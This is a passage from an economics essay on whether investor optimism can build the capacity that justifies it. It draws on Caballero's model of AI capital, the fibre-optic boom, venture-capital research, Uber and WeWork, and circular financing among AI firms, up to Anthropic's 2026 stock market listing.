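The overestimate also has to last long enough. Investors in the model are Bayesian, which means that they start with an estimate and revise it as evidence arrives. If results never confirm the excess return, their estimate after t years is

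x = x₀/(1 + h₀t),

where x₀ is the first estimate and h₀ is the initial speed of learning. They learn faster if they were less sure of their first estimate or if the evidence is clearer.

In Caballero's model, the economy does better if investors are slow to notice that they have overestimated the return. In both example paths, they start by overestimating it by five percentage points, about 17 times the minimum. On the first path h₀ is 0.05, and after four years they still overestimate the return by 4.2 points. Capital passes the threshold in time, and the economy reaches the high state. On the other path h₀ is 1, and the overestimate shrinks to one point in four years. It drops below x* before capital reaches 1.28. The price of capital then falls abruptly, and companies let the extra capital wear out until capital is back at 1.15.

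With the paper's illustrative values, wages are about 3.5% higher in the high state than in the low one, although workers' share of total income falls from 67% to 62%. Wages never drop below their starting level even if the boom fails, partly because workers are assumed to always have jobs and own no shares. The burden of the boom falls on the owners, who consume less while it lasts and buy capital at prices that later fall.

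In the illustration, one unit of AI capital does the work of 0.42 units of labour, with the whole human workforce counted as one unit. Small changes to this figure would change the outcome. At 0.44, the low state would disappear, and correct prices would take the economy to the high state without any overvaluation. At 0.39, the high state would disappear, and an overvaluation would leave nothing permanent. An overvaluation is therefore useful only if the technology is good enough to sustain a larger economy but not good enough for correctly priced investment to build it. Caballero did not fit the numbers to data, so they don't indicate whether AI is such a technology.

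Caballero cites one finding that fits the model. The economists Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds fall around major AI releases. Investors might be anticipating the high state's lower interest rate, but yields can fall for many other reasons.

### From shared confidence to slow learning

In Caballero's January 2026 draft, investors don't make this mistake. They all become optimistic together, the price of capital jumps, and the resulting investment produces an economy that justifies the price. If they lose confidence partway through, prices and investment collapse, which proves their pessimism right even without any bad news about AI. The boom and the crash are both self-fulfilling, like the two stable outcomes in the example of the ten investors.

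Caballero kept this account in a draft of 13 May but replaced it in the version of 11 June. In the June and July versions, the belief in an excess return is false throughout, and the boom ends because investors learn from evidence. So the expectation is not strictly self-fulfilling, because investors never receive the return they expected, although their mistake can permanently change the economy.

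The January and May drafts imply that confidence alone can move an economy from the low state to the high one when prices are otherwise correct, provided investment responds to prices neither too strongly nor too weakly. In the July version it can't. The early drafts used an approximate rule for how much owners spend during the boom, whereas the July version calculates their spending from what is left after investment. Whether confidence alone is enough may depend on modelling choices like this one. Caballero called the early version "a possibility argument", and that description suits the July version too.

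### Fibre-optic cable

In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to fill it. NYU's Stern business school estimated that they spent about $30 billion on 90 million miles of fibre. According to slides from Columbia Business School, investment in telecoms and fibre averaged 0.8% of US GDP a year from 1996 to 2003, compared with a projected 2.8% for AI from 2025 to 2032.

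The companies built far more than they could sell. *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* (Deseret News, 2001) reported that the price of a ten-year contract for a line able to carry nearly 600 conversations had fallen from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million. Spending on telecoms equipment grew by 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, then fell by 24% in 2001, according to *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (The Seattle Times, 2002). One obstacle was that fibre under a street is useless until somebody connects it to a building, and in Seattle a connection of a few hundred feet could cost $200,000.

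Much of the fibre laid during the telecoms boom became useful later. According to TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses*, the surviving telecoms companies could use existing strands for a fraction of the cost of digging new trenches. The price of bandwidth kept falling for two decades, which helped make cloud computing affordable. Advisor Perspectives' *The AI Bubble's Shaky Math* (2025) points out that fibre from the boom still works today.

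But the economy also paid for capacity that it didn't need yet, and some that it never used. Instead of spending $100 on cable that sits idle for ten years, someone could invest $61 at 5% and have the $100 when the cable is needed. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, notes that many companies are laying new fibre even though miles of cable from the 1990s have never carried any data. Companies would also have laid some fibre without the boom, though it is unclear how much, so only part of what remains is due to the overvaluation.

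The fibre boom is only partly an example of Caballero's mechanism. In the model's high state, capital earns enough for its owners to replace it as it wears out. After the crash, few companies would have laid the same fibre again at the prices they could charge for using it. The fibre remained available because it lasts for decades in the ground and costs little to maintain.

### Do AI chips leave as much?

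AI chips don't have this advantage. The website ARPU reports that companies typically write off AI chips and servers over four to five years. Cooling and electrical equipment lasts 10 to 15 years, and the building and its grid connection can last 20.

According to the Columbia slides, computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a large AI data centre, including its power supply. According to a Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance summary of a talk by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist who studies data-centre financing, it makes up half of AI investment as a whole. If the computing equipment lasts five years, everything else lasts 20, and each loses value evenly, between $24 and $38 of every $100 spent would remain after five years. This estimate is high because much of the cooling and electrical equipment wears out in less than 20 years.

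If customers arrive five years late, the owner of unused fibre can still connect them, while the owner of a data centre may have to replace most of the equipment. Old chips may still work after their owners have written them off, but they compete with newer ones that do more with the same electricity. The AI boom therefore seems likely to leave less usable equipment per dollar than the fibre boom did, with buildings and power supplies making up more of what remains. Some of the money also pays for research. A better way of training an AI system remains useful after the chips used to test it are scrapped, but Caballero's model doesn't include this kind of knowledge.

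In the model, short-lived chips could still add lasting capacity if they earned enough to pay for their replacement. Faster obsolescence makes this harder. In the May draft, Caballero treats obsolescence as extra depreciation and shows that it can remove the high state. With the July illustration's other values unchanged, raising depreciation from 5% to 5.2% a year removes it. If the economy had room for much more AI capital, the high state could return, but only if depreciation stayed below about 7.4%. Chips that last five years lose about 20% of their value a year, although other kinds of capital last much longer.

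This calculation is probably too pessimistic because it holds AI's productivity fixed. Chips become obsolete quickly partly because better ones replace them, and more productive AI makes the high state easier to sustain in the model.

### What is left for the company

The fibre outlasted many of the companies that paid for it. By 2002, Global Crossing, 360Networks, Winstar and Exodus Communications had all filed for bankruptcy protection. Bankruptcy can even make such assets more useful to everyone else.

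Suppose a company borrows $800 million at 8% towards a network costing $1 billion, and expects to earn $120 million a year from it. Then the price of bandwidth falls by 85%, as it did for the line in the *Deseret News* report. Ignoring running costs, the network now earns $18 million a year, less than the $64 million the company owes in interest, and the company goes bankrupt. A competitor buys the network for $150 million, so the shareholders lose everything and the lenders lose most of their money. At the new price, the competitor earns 12% a year on its purchase, and customers pay $18 million a year for capacity the builder expected to sell for $120 million.

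Caballero's model can't show which companies survive, because it treats all capital as one pool whose owners share the same beliefs. Even in the high state, some of the companies that built the capital could have failed and sold it to others.

An overvalued company that survives may not keep the gains from the capacity it builds. Pástor and Veronesi note that new technology raises productivity permanently but profits only temporarily, and that in the long run the benefits tend to go to workers and consumers. If several companies build the same kind of capacity, competition will pass much of its value to their customers. An overvalued company benefits from its capacity only if it survives until demand arrives and its rivals can't get similar capacity cheaply, for example by buying it from a bankrupt competitor.

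## Does early money make winners? Evidence from venture capital

Start-ups that raise a lot of money early tend to do better than those that raise little. Economists call the part of this gap caused by the money "treatment" and the part caused by investors picking better companies "selection". Investors' expectations can be self-fulfilling only if some of the gap is treatment.

Suppose investors can choose among 100 start-ups. Half are strong, with a 40% chance of success without outside money, and half are weak, with a 10% chance. Money adds five percentage points to any company's chance. The investors are good but imperfect judges, so they fund 40 strong companies and 10 weak ones. On average, 39% of the funded companies succeed, compared with 16% of the rest. The money accounts for only five points of that 23-point gap.

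Companies backed by experienced venture capitalists go public more often than other investors' companies do. In *How Smart Is Smart Money?*, Sørensen (2007) tried to separate the effect of selection from that of the investors' influence. A start-up may get an experienced investor because it is excellent, or because few better start-ups were looking for money at the time. The second reason has nothing to do with the start-up's own quality, so Sørensen used this kind of variation to compare the two effects, and found that selection was almost twice as important as influence. That leaves roughly a third of the advantage for influence, which would include advice and contacts as well as money.

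### How well do investors choose?

Selection can explain much of the gap only if investors can recognise good companies, and they often can't. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) gives the example of Google. The venture firm Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in 1999 and made 320 times its money. A partner at Bessemer Ventures, another leading firm, had a friend who rented her garage to Google's founders, but the partner reportedly didn't want to go near the garage.

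Jang and Kaplan, in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, studied more than 8,000 potential deals at one early-stage venture firm. The companies that the firm scored and invested in did better than those it scored and turned down, which in turn did better than those it never scored. The firm's money may have helped the companies it invested in, but it can't explain why the companies it scored and turned down did better than the unscored ones. The firm therefore had some ability to pick better companies, though Jang and Kaplan describe its choices as noisy.

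Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) are more sceptical. In *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, they used data on 26,522 start-ups and 8,249 investors, and replaced each investor's deals with random ones from the same year, industry and region. Very large successes were no more common in the real portfolios than in the random ones. The real portfolios were only about two percentage points less likely to consist entirely of companies that never raised another round.

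These findings are compatible with Jang and Kaplan's. Every company in the random portfolios had already persuaded some venture capitalist to invest, so the test shows little about how well investors reject the many companies that no venture capitalist funds. Knicker and colleagues also measure success by the size of a company's next funding round relative to the last. This measure counts a company as a success if it raises a huge round and then collapses, and as a failure if it stops raising money because it no longer needs any from investors.

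*The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018) examines why some venture firms keep outperforming others. It covers investments that US venture firms made between 1961 and 2008, about 20% of which ended with the company going public. Each additional company that went public among a firm's first ten investments raised the share of its later investments that went public by about 1.6 percentage points. The effect was half as large in comparisons between investments made in the same year, state, industry and stage of company.

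To test whether skill explained this, the study replaced each firm's own early record with the average record of other investors who had made the same kinds of investment at the same time. That average can't reflect the firm's talent for picking or advising individual companies, yet it predicted the firm's later success just as well. Firms with early successes showed no special talent for choosing new industries or regions, but they started to invest in later rounds, when there is less uncertainty, and alongside more investors.

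Nanda and colleagues conclude that even lucky early success gives a venture firm a reputation that attracts better deals. Hsu had earlier found that founders accept lower valuations from more prestigious investors. If people believe a venture firm is skilled, it can therefore invest in better companies, whose success then makes it look skilled. Little of this advantage is left after about 60 investments.

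*Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) gives more weight to skill. Among over 100,000 people at US venture firms, 5% of venture capitalists produced 90% of the profits, and education and previous jobs helped predict who would succeed. The concentration of profits is weak evidence of skill, because a few huge successes would produce it even if everyone chose at random. The link with education and experience is stronger evidence, although a good university or employer can also provide the contacts that lead to good deals.

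### When money is plentiful

If money makes winners, start-ups should do better when investors have more of it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied 12,285 US start-ups that first raised money between 1985 and 2004, and followed them until 2010. They compared quarters when investors funded unusually many start-ups with quarters when they funded fewer. The last three rows of the table cover only companies that went public.

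| | Active quarters | Quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average valuation on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Successful companies funded in active quarters were worth more than those funded in other quarters, and other inventors cited their patents more often. This suggests that investors were backing riskier and more original companies. If investors had only lowered their standards, the successful companies should have been worth less too.

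It is less clear that active quarters produced more value overall. Multiplying the share of start-ups that went public by the average valuation of those that did gives $38 million per start-up in active quarters and $26 million in quieter ones. But part of this difference comes from the companies' industries and when they went public. After adjusting for such factors, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf estimate that moving from a fairly quiet quarter to a fairly busy one raises the valuation of companies that go public by $54 million, or about 17% of the average. The share of start-ups that went public was nearly 25% lower for active quarters, so the larger successes may not have made up for the extra failures.

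Investors might also have put in more money at those times because risky new technologies had just appeared. To rule this out, the researchers relied on how pension funds and university endowments invest. These institutions often decide on a total amount for private companies, which includes both venture funds and buyout funds, which purchase established businesses. When buyout funds raise a lot, venture funds therefore tend to get more as well, whatever is happening in technology. The researchers isolated the part of venture investment that they could predict from buyout funds' fundraising one to two years earlier. With this measure, the pattern of more failures and bigger successes was stronger.

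So plentiful money changes outcomes, but largely by changing which companies get funded. The same investors took more risks in active quarters, as the theory of financing risk predicts if they worry less about later rounds. That matters a great deal to an unusual company that nobody would have backed in a quiet year, but it doesn't show that a company already certain of funding would gain from having more. Some of the extra failures may have come from crowding, since each start-up had more funded competitors.

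According to the Smith School of Business, researchers found that more competition among venture capital investors leads to more start-ups being funded and successfully sold or listed, but the most promising ones may struggle after the funding rounds end.

### What a first cheque does

Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, measured the effect of funding more directly, using grants from the US Department of Energy to small technology companies. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win, and a separate office decides the number. On average, a competition has about ten applicants and fewer than two winners. Companies just above the cutoff should closely resemble those just below it, so a jump in later results at the cutoff is probably due to the grant.

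A first-stage grant of $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. It also raised the chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63% and led to about three times as many patents within three years. The effects were larger for young companies, for newer technologies such as solar and wind power, and when venture capital was scarce.

Howell thinks the grant money mattered because it paid for prototypes. For example, Oscilla Power, which was developing a way to generate electricity from ocean waves, won a grant in May 2011 for engineering and testing. It raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November, and its chief executive said the test results had helped. The grant is less likely to have worked by persuading investors that the government had found a good company. The officials' rankings didn't predict which companies would succeed, so a well-informed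 investor would have learned nothing from the award.

Winners of the first grant could apply for another $1 million. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of Howell's research, reports that this larger grant had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents, weighted by citations. However, almost 40% of first-grant winners didn't apply, disproportionately those that had already raised venture capital. The result therefore shows that the second grant did little for the remaining companies, but it is weaker evidence of what $1 million would do for a stronger company.

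Money also has little effect if it goes to companies that can't use it to grow. Most US states offer tax credits to angel investors, who put their own money into young companies. NBER reports that the credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18% but didn't appear to create high-tech companies or jobs. The extra money went to relatively slow-growing companies, and some of it replaced investment that would have happened anyway.

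In one experiment, donations too small to buy anything useful still attracted more money. Healy (2014) describes how van de Rijt and colleagues picked 200 new projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds creative projects, and donated to a random half of them. Other people then gave to 70% of those projects, compared with 39% of the rest. In a second test, other people gave to 32% of projects that received no gift from the researchers, 74% of those that received a gift of 1% of their goal, and 87% of those that received four separate gifts totalling 4%. The difference between 74% and 87% was not statistically significant.

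A gift of 1% hardly changes what a project can do, so the effect must have come from other donors' reactions to it. Howell found no sign of such an effect among venture capitalists, perhaps because they have more reason than a small donor to examine a project themselves. The Kickstarter experiment also measured only whether projects attracted money, not whether they turned out well. But in both studies the first money had the most effect, and there is little sign that much larger sums had proportionately larger effects. This fits the earlier argument that feedback strength falls as a company's funding grows.

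### Kingmaking

Some venture capitalists try to make a young company win by giving it so much money that customers, staff and other investors treat it as the winner, a practice known as kingmaking. In *Kingmaking Is How VCs Try to Buy Winners*, Calhoun, an investor, distinguishes industries that need large sums, such as frontier AI and defence, from those where investors use money to "manufacture the appearance of inevitability". He thinks the second use is more common and can work under specific conditions.

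Announcing a funding round may matter as much as the cash. In Stanford GSB's *VC Funding Signals Growth Strategy*, the researcher Davila argues that the announcement shows employees that they work for a good company and shows the market which start-up to watch.

In December 2025 the technology news site TechCrunch reported that kingmaking was happening much earlier in AI companies' lives than in previous booms. Its main example was DualEntry, a one-year-old maker of AI accounting software that had raised $90 million at a valuation of $415 million. An investor who had turned the company down said its sales were running at about $400,000 a year that summer, which would make the valuation about 1,000 times sales. One of DualEntry's founders replied that sales were considerably higher by the time the deal closed.

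Investors told TechCrunch that large companies prefer to buy important software from a well-funded start-up because they expect it to survive. In the 2010s, investors usually waited until a company's third or fourth major round before using money to help it beat its rivals, but DualEntry was raising its first. Sceptics can point to Convoy, a freight company, and Bird, which rented out electric scooters. Both raised very large sums and collapsed in 2023.

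Kingmaking resembles the earlier example in which a large investor's public commitment to company A leaves company B unable to reach its funding target. It works less well if B also has a rich backer. Two of DualEntry's competitors, Rillet and Campfire, each raised about $100 million in 2025. If all three companies have plenty of money, a customer who wants a supplier that will last has no reason to choose among them by the size of their funding rounds. Investors may then have paid for three sales forces to compete for the same customers.

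Venture capital has become more concentrated. *Four AI giants just raised $188 billion* (Fritjofsson and Sellers, 2026) reports that investors put $300 billion into start-ups in the first quarter of 2026, of which $188 billion went to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo. US investment was almost three times what it was a year earlier, but the number of deals fell by 26%, so the average deal was about four times as large. Other start-ups raised the remaining $112 billion, which was still in line with recent quarterly highs, so the four largest companies had not left them short of money. We can't tell from these figures whether the money will make the four companies win.

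### Uber and WeWork

The Japanese investment group SoftBank put billions of dollars into both Uber, the ride-hailing company, and WeWork, which rented office buildings and sublet desks and rooms in them. Both grew fast and lost a lot of money. Uber became profitable, and WeWork went bankrupt.

| | Uber | WeWork |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2018 | $11.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Operating loss in 2018 | $3.0 billion | $1.7 billion |
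| Loss per dollar of revenue | 27 cents | 93 cents |
| Valuation on joining the stock market | $82 billion (2019) | $9 billion (2021) |
| Situation in 2023 | First annual operating profit, $1.1 billion | Filed for bankruptcy |

Uber used investors' money to offer cheap rides and pay bonuses to drivers. More drivers in a city meant shorter waits, which attracted more passengers and kept the drivers busier. Uber could also spread the cost of its software over more trips. Between 2018 and 2023, passengers' total spending on its services rose from $50 billion to $138 billion, and its operating result went from a loss of 6 cents per dollar spent to a profit of almost 1 cent. Its operating losses from 2016 to 2022 totaled about $29 billion, compared with an operating profit of $2.8 billion in 2024.

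The same strategy failed where a rival could match it. Uber was losing about $1 billion a year in China when it sold its business there to its local competitor, Didi, in 2016. It sold its Southeast Asian business to another competitor, Grab, in 2018. Passengers and drivers can keep two apps on their phones, so cheap rides attracted customers to Uber but didn't stop them from switching. In the United States, Uber's smaller rival Lyft survived.

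SoftBank's part in Uber's success is easy to overstate. In January 2018 a group it led bought about 17.5% of the company, but only $1.25 billion of the money went to Uber. The rest went to existing shareholders, who sold at a valuation of about $48 billion, some 30% below the previous funding round. SoftBank also owned stakes in Didi and Grab and wanted Uber to concentrate on its main markets, so it may have helped Uber more by discouraging expensive price wars than its money did.

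SoftBank largely created WeWork's high valuation. It agreed to invest $4.4 billion in 2017, and a further investment in January 2019 valued the company at $47 billion. When WeWork tried to sell shares to the public later that year, other investors read its accounts and refused to pay close to that price. WeWork cancelled the sale in September, and in October SoftBank rescued it at a valuation of about $8 billion. A large investor that moves first can reassure others, but here the other investors had enough information to reject SoftBank's valuation.

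WeWork's accounts showed that growth would not end its losses. In 2018 it spent about $1.5 billion running its open buildings, mostly on rent, and recorded another $0.3 billion of depreciation on furniture and fittings. These costs used up its entire revenue of $1.8 billion before any spending on marketing, head office or new sites. Doubling its desks required roughly doubling its rented space, so growth brought few cost advantages. Many customers could leave at a month's notice, and other landlords could copy its offices.

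WeWork had also promised landlords about $47 billion in future rent, while its customers had committed to pay only about $4 billion. These leases worked like debt, because WeWork owed the rent whether or not anyone used the desks. Uber mostly relied on drivers who supplied their own cars, so its costs fell when demand did. The pandemic hurt both companies and emptied many of WeWork's offices, but investors had rejected WeWork's valuation months earlier.

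Two companies are too few to establish a general rule, and nobody knows whether Uber would have done as well with half the money. But the comparison suggests what to look for in other cases.

### When the advantage lasts

Growth helps a company only if each additional customer brings in more than they cost to serve. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on software and earns $10 a year from each customer after the cost of serving them. With 5 million customers it loses $50 million a year, and with 20 million it makes $100 million. Investors can reasonably fund that growth. If the company loses $1 a year on each customer instead, the same growth raises its annual loss from $105 million to $120 million.

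The customers also have to stay once the company stops subsidising them. Suppose it spends $60 to attract a customer who then brings in $20 a year. If 80% of customers stay each year, the average customer stays for five years and brings in $100. If only half stay each year, the average customer brings in $40, and the company never recovers the $60. Switching costs, meaning the expense and trouble of changing supplier, can therefore determine whether the company recovers its subsidy. Fritjofsson and Sellers similarly think AI start-ups are most at risk if they lack a strong brand, switching costs or economies of scale.

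Raising money gives a company no lead if its rivals can raise as much and spend it the same way, even if the company has loyal, profitable customers. Money is most likely to create a lasting advantage when a company gets it before its rivals can and spends it on something they can't quickly copy. A company's first funding also seems to matter more than later funding, because it can pay for the test or prototype that shows whether the business works.

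Accounting software meets some of these conditions. Once a business has moved its financial records to a new system, it has good reason not to move them again, so an early lead for DualEntry, Rillet or Campfire could last. But this reluctance to switch also makes it harder for them to win customers from established suppliers. Investors have given all three enough money to try to win those customers.

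## The AI investment boom, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each raised more money than Uber or WeWork ever did. They have also promised to pay their suppliers much more than they have raised, mostly for computing power. *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025) describes how chipmakers such as Nvidia sell to cloud providers such as Microsoft, which run data centres and rent computing power to AI companies.

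Many of these companies also finance each other. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that buys the supplier's products. The customer's orders then raise the supplier's sales and perhaps its share price, which leaves the supplier with more to invest.

### AMD pays a customer in shares

In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD used its own shares to win a large order from OpenAI. It gave OpenAI a warrant (a right to buy shares at a fixed price) for up to 160 million new AMD shares at one cent each. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US stock market regulator, lists the conditions.

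OpenAI earns the AMD shares in instalments, the first once AMD has delivered enough chips to fill one gigawatt of data centres (the industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw). To earn all the shares, OpenAI or its partners have to buy six gigawatts' worth of chips, and AMD's share price has to reach a series of targets, ending at $600. OpenAI has made a binding commitment to buy only the first gigawatt's worth.

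AMD's market value before the announcement was $267 billion, according to RTÉ, or about $165 a share. The shares opened 33% higher on the day of the announcement, TBPN Digest (2025) reported. According to Finviz, 160 million shares were worth about $34 billion by late morning, which implies a price of about $212 a share.

| | Before the deal | Morning of the announcement | At the final target |
|---|---|---|---|
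| AMD's share price | $165 | $212 | $600 |
| Value of the 1.62 billion existing shares | $267 billion | $343 billion | $972 billion |
| Value of OpenAI's 160 million shares, if it earns them all | $26 billion | $34 billion | $96 billion |

AMD's existing shareholders gained $76 billion that morning, more than twice what all the AMD shares OpenAI could earn would have been worth. If OpenAI earns every share, the existing shareholders will still own 91% of AMD.

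The warrant works like a discount on AMD's chips, and the contract treats it as one for tax purposes. AMD has kept the exact schedule secret, but if OpenAI earns the same number of shares for each gigawatt, the discount per gigawatt is worth $4.4 billion at a share price of $165, $5.7 billion at $212 and $16 billion at $600. When investors' enthusiasm raises AMD's share price, its chips become cheaper for OpenAI without AMD spending any cash. OpenAI then has more reason to order chips, and its orders raise AMD's earnings.

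The same link makes the deal fragile. If AMD's share price stalls, OpenAI misses the later instalments and has less reason to keep buying chips. But the price targets protect AMD's shareholders, who give up the last instalment only if their shares have more than tripled.

The jump in AMD's share price doesn't show that the expectation was self-fulfilling, because investors could reasonably pay more for the shares after a large order from a leading AI company. RTÉ reported that analysts expected AMD's revenue to be about $33 billion that year, and AMD's chief executive said the deal would bring in tens of billions of dollars by 2027.

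The contract is better evidence. In it, AMD describes the warrant as a "material inducement" for OpenAI to sign, so the shares helped to win the order. OpenAI said only that the warrant would "further align strategic interests". AMD might have won the order with an ordinary discount, but that would have cost it cash.

Other suppliers have made similar offers. *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on circular deals, describes a contract that the cloud company Akamai signed with Anthropic in September 2026. Anthropic agreed to buy $11.6 billion of services over seven years and received a warrant for about 5% of Akamai's shares. Signing gave Anthropic the right to buy about 2% of the shares, and each further $3 billion it spends adds roughly another 1%.

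### Nvidia's stakes and guarantees

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, invests mostly in its customers. In September 2025 it agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which promised to fill new data centres with Nvidia's chips. By February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was describing a series of smaller investments that would total no more than $100 billion.

In August 2026 Nvidia signed a guarantee for a data centre in Ohio that will supply OpenAI. A company linked to SB Energy, an affiliate of SoftBank, is developing the site, and Nvidia is its only chip supplier. Nvidia had considered guaranteeing $250 billion, but Lee reports that the contract limits the guarantee to $105 billion.

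The headline figures for these deals are much larger than the firm commitments.

| Deal | Announced or discussed | Firm commitment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's purchases from AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips | 1 gigawatt |
| Nvidia's investment in OpenAI | Up to $100 billion | No fixed total |
| Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio site | $250 billion | At most $105 billion |

A guarantee costs Nvidia nothing as long as OpenAI pays its bills, but it can greatly reduce the cost of building. Suppose lenders would charge 9% a year on a $50 billion project that depends on OpenAI alone, but only 6% if Nvidia promises to pay when OpenAI can't. The guarantee then saves $1.5 billion a year. Lenders trust the promise partly because Nvidia's valuation is high. However, if Nvidia did have to pay, it would probably be when AI companies were in trouble and buying fewer chips.

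Nvidia's stakes in other companies rose from $35.1 billion in late January 2026 to $93.9 billion in late July, according to Lee. This increase includes share price gains as well as new investments, and some of the companies may not be Nvidia's customers. Smith cites several smaller deals from 2025. For example, Nvidia planned to invest up to $2 billion in Elon Musk's AI company xAI and agreed to buy $6.3 billion of cloud services from CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips.

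Some of the money passes through several companies. Lee follows $10 billion that SoftBank raised by selling bonds and paid to OpenAI on 1 October 2026. OpenAI uses such money to buy Nvidia's chips and to pay rent to SoftBank's energy affiliate. Nvidia guarantees the rent and owns shares in OpenAI.

The cloud company Oracle also depends heavily on OpenAI. Its customers have signed contracts for $638 billion of future services, and OpenAI accounts for about half. In July 2026, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to the lowest investment-grade level. S&P was concerned that if OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would be left with data-centre leases it couldn't cancel.

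### How much of the investment is circular?

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, has tried to measure how common these arrangements are. In *Circular relationships among AI firms*, Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) started with 1,246 AI companies, including makers of chips, data centres, models and applications. They took investment deals from the PitchBook database and trading relationships from the FactSet database, then checked for missing links by hand.

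They found 972 cases between 2021 and 2025 in which one AI company had invested in another. By value, 55.2% of deals that funded AI companies included another AI company as an investor, and 28.7% of deals in which AI companies invested had another AI company as the target.

In the study, an investment counts as circular if the two companies also traded with each other at any time in those five years. Circular deals made up 16.1% of the deals between AI companies but 46.4% of the value of those deals. Multiplying 55.2% by 46.4% suggests that circular deals accounted for about a quarter of the investment that AI companies received. In 64% of the circular relationships, the investor supplied the company it invested in.

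This is probably too high, because the researchers knew the size of each funding round but not how much each investor had contributed. Suppose an AI company raises $10 billion, $1 billion from its chip supplier and $9 billion from pension funds. The study would count all $10 billion as circular. The data therefore don't establish Lee's headline claim that 55% of the investment circulates within the industry. The method may also explain part of the gap between 16.1% and 46.4%, since a large round has more investors and is more likely to include a supplier.

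The definition is also broad. If a company bought chips in 2021 and the chipmaker invested in it in 2025, the investment counts as circular even if the two events were unrelated. In other respects the study may understate the problem. It leaves out deals of undisclosed value. It also leaves out Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee, which was signed after the study period and wouldn't have counted as an investment.

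Frost and colleagues also explain why a supplier might sensibly invest in its customers. A chipmaker can see how heavily a customer uses its chips and how fast that customer is growing, so it may judge the risk better than a bank. A customer may also invest in a supplier to secure something it can't do without.

### Inflated sales or sensible finance?

Smith distinguishes round-tripping from vendor financing, which looks similar. In round-tripping, two companies buy from each other so that both seem to be growing. For example, two start-ups might each buy a million dollars of advertising on the other's website and show investors a million dollars of new revenue. This sometimes happened in the dot-com boom, and it is illegal if the companies secretly arrange it. In vendor financing, a supplier funds a customer that wants the product and plans to make money using it.

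Vendor financing can also mislead investors. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI company, which spends the money on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and $6 billion in profit, but it has in effect swapped chips that cost it $4 billion for shares. It makes the $6 billion if the shares turn out to be worth $10 billion, breaks even if they are worth $4 billion, and loses $4 billion if they are worthless.

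If investors value the chipmaker at 25 times its annual profit and assume the extra $6 billion will recur every year, they will add $150 billion to its valuation. They would be making the same mistake as the conglomerates' investors, who ignored where earnings growth came from. The higher valuation also makes it easier for the chipmaker to finance more customers.

Nvidia doesn't say how much of its revenue comes from customers it has financed, but its accounts suggest a rough limit. Its stakes in unlisted companies, which would include OpenAI, grew by $28.9 billion in the six months to late July 2026. Even if the whole increase was new investment and the companies spent all of it on Nvidia's chips, that would be less than a third of Nvidia's $96.2 billion in sales in the last three months of that period. Most of Nvidia's sales therefore don't depend on its own investments in start-ups. They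 may still depend on money from other suppliers, or from lenders who rely on Nvidia's guarantees.

Whether the financing is sensible depends on how much the final customers will pay. Lee points out that in the telecoms boom around 2000, equipment makers lent money to phone companies that had no revenue, whereas OpenAI has tens of billions of dollars in revenue. According to DW, circular financing was also a factor in the dot-com crash, but many observers think the AI boom has more solid foundations.

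### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's accounts are the most detailed source on the demand. The company published them in October 2026, before its initial public offering.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times the figure for the same period of 2025, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% on the second quarter.

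Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of the year, but almost all of it came from an accounting rule. The company had sold notes that convert into shares, and as its valuation rose, it had to record the increase in the value of those shares as a loss. Without this and some other non-cash items, it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion.

Investors were enthusiastic about Anthropic's IPO. The company increased the sale from 825 million to 980 million shares and still priced them above the planned range (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). On the first day of trading, the shares opened 34% above the IPO price (Euronews, 2026, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*) and closed 17% above it (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*).

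| Anthropic's listing, 18 and 19 November 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Planned price range | $70 to $78 |
| Offer price | $83 |
| Valuation at the offer price | $1.5 trillion |
| Money raised | $81.3 billion |
| First price on the stock market | $111.50 |
| Price at the end of the first day | Just over $97 |

The high valuation let Anthropic raise money by selling a small share of the company. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company sold about 956 million of the shares itself, and existing shareholders sold the rest. Anthropic therefore received about $79 billion for roughly 5% of the company. In December 2025 its valuation was $183 billion (Your AI Reference, 2026). Raising the same amount at that valuation would have required selling 30% of the company.

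The first-day gain went to the investors who had bought at $83. Anthropic would have received about $13 billion more if it had sold its shares at the closing price, although a higher share price will make it cheaper for the company to raise money or pay staff in future.

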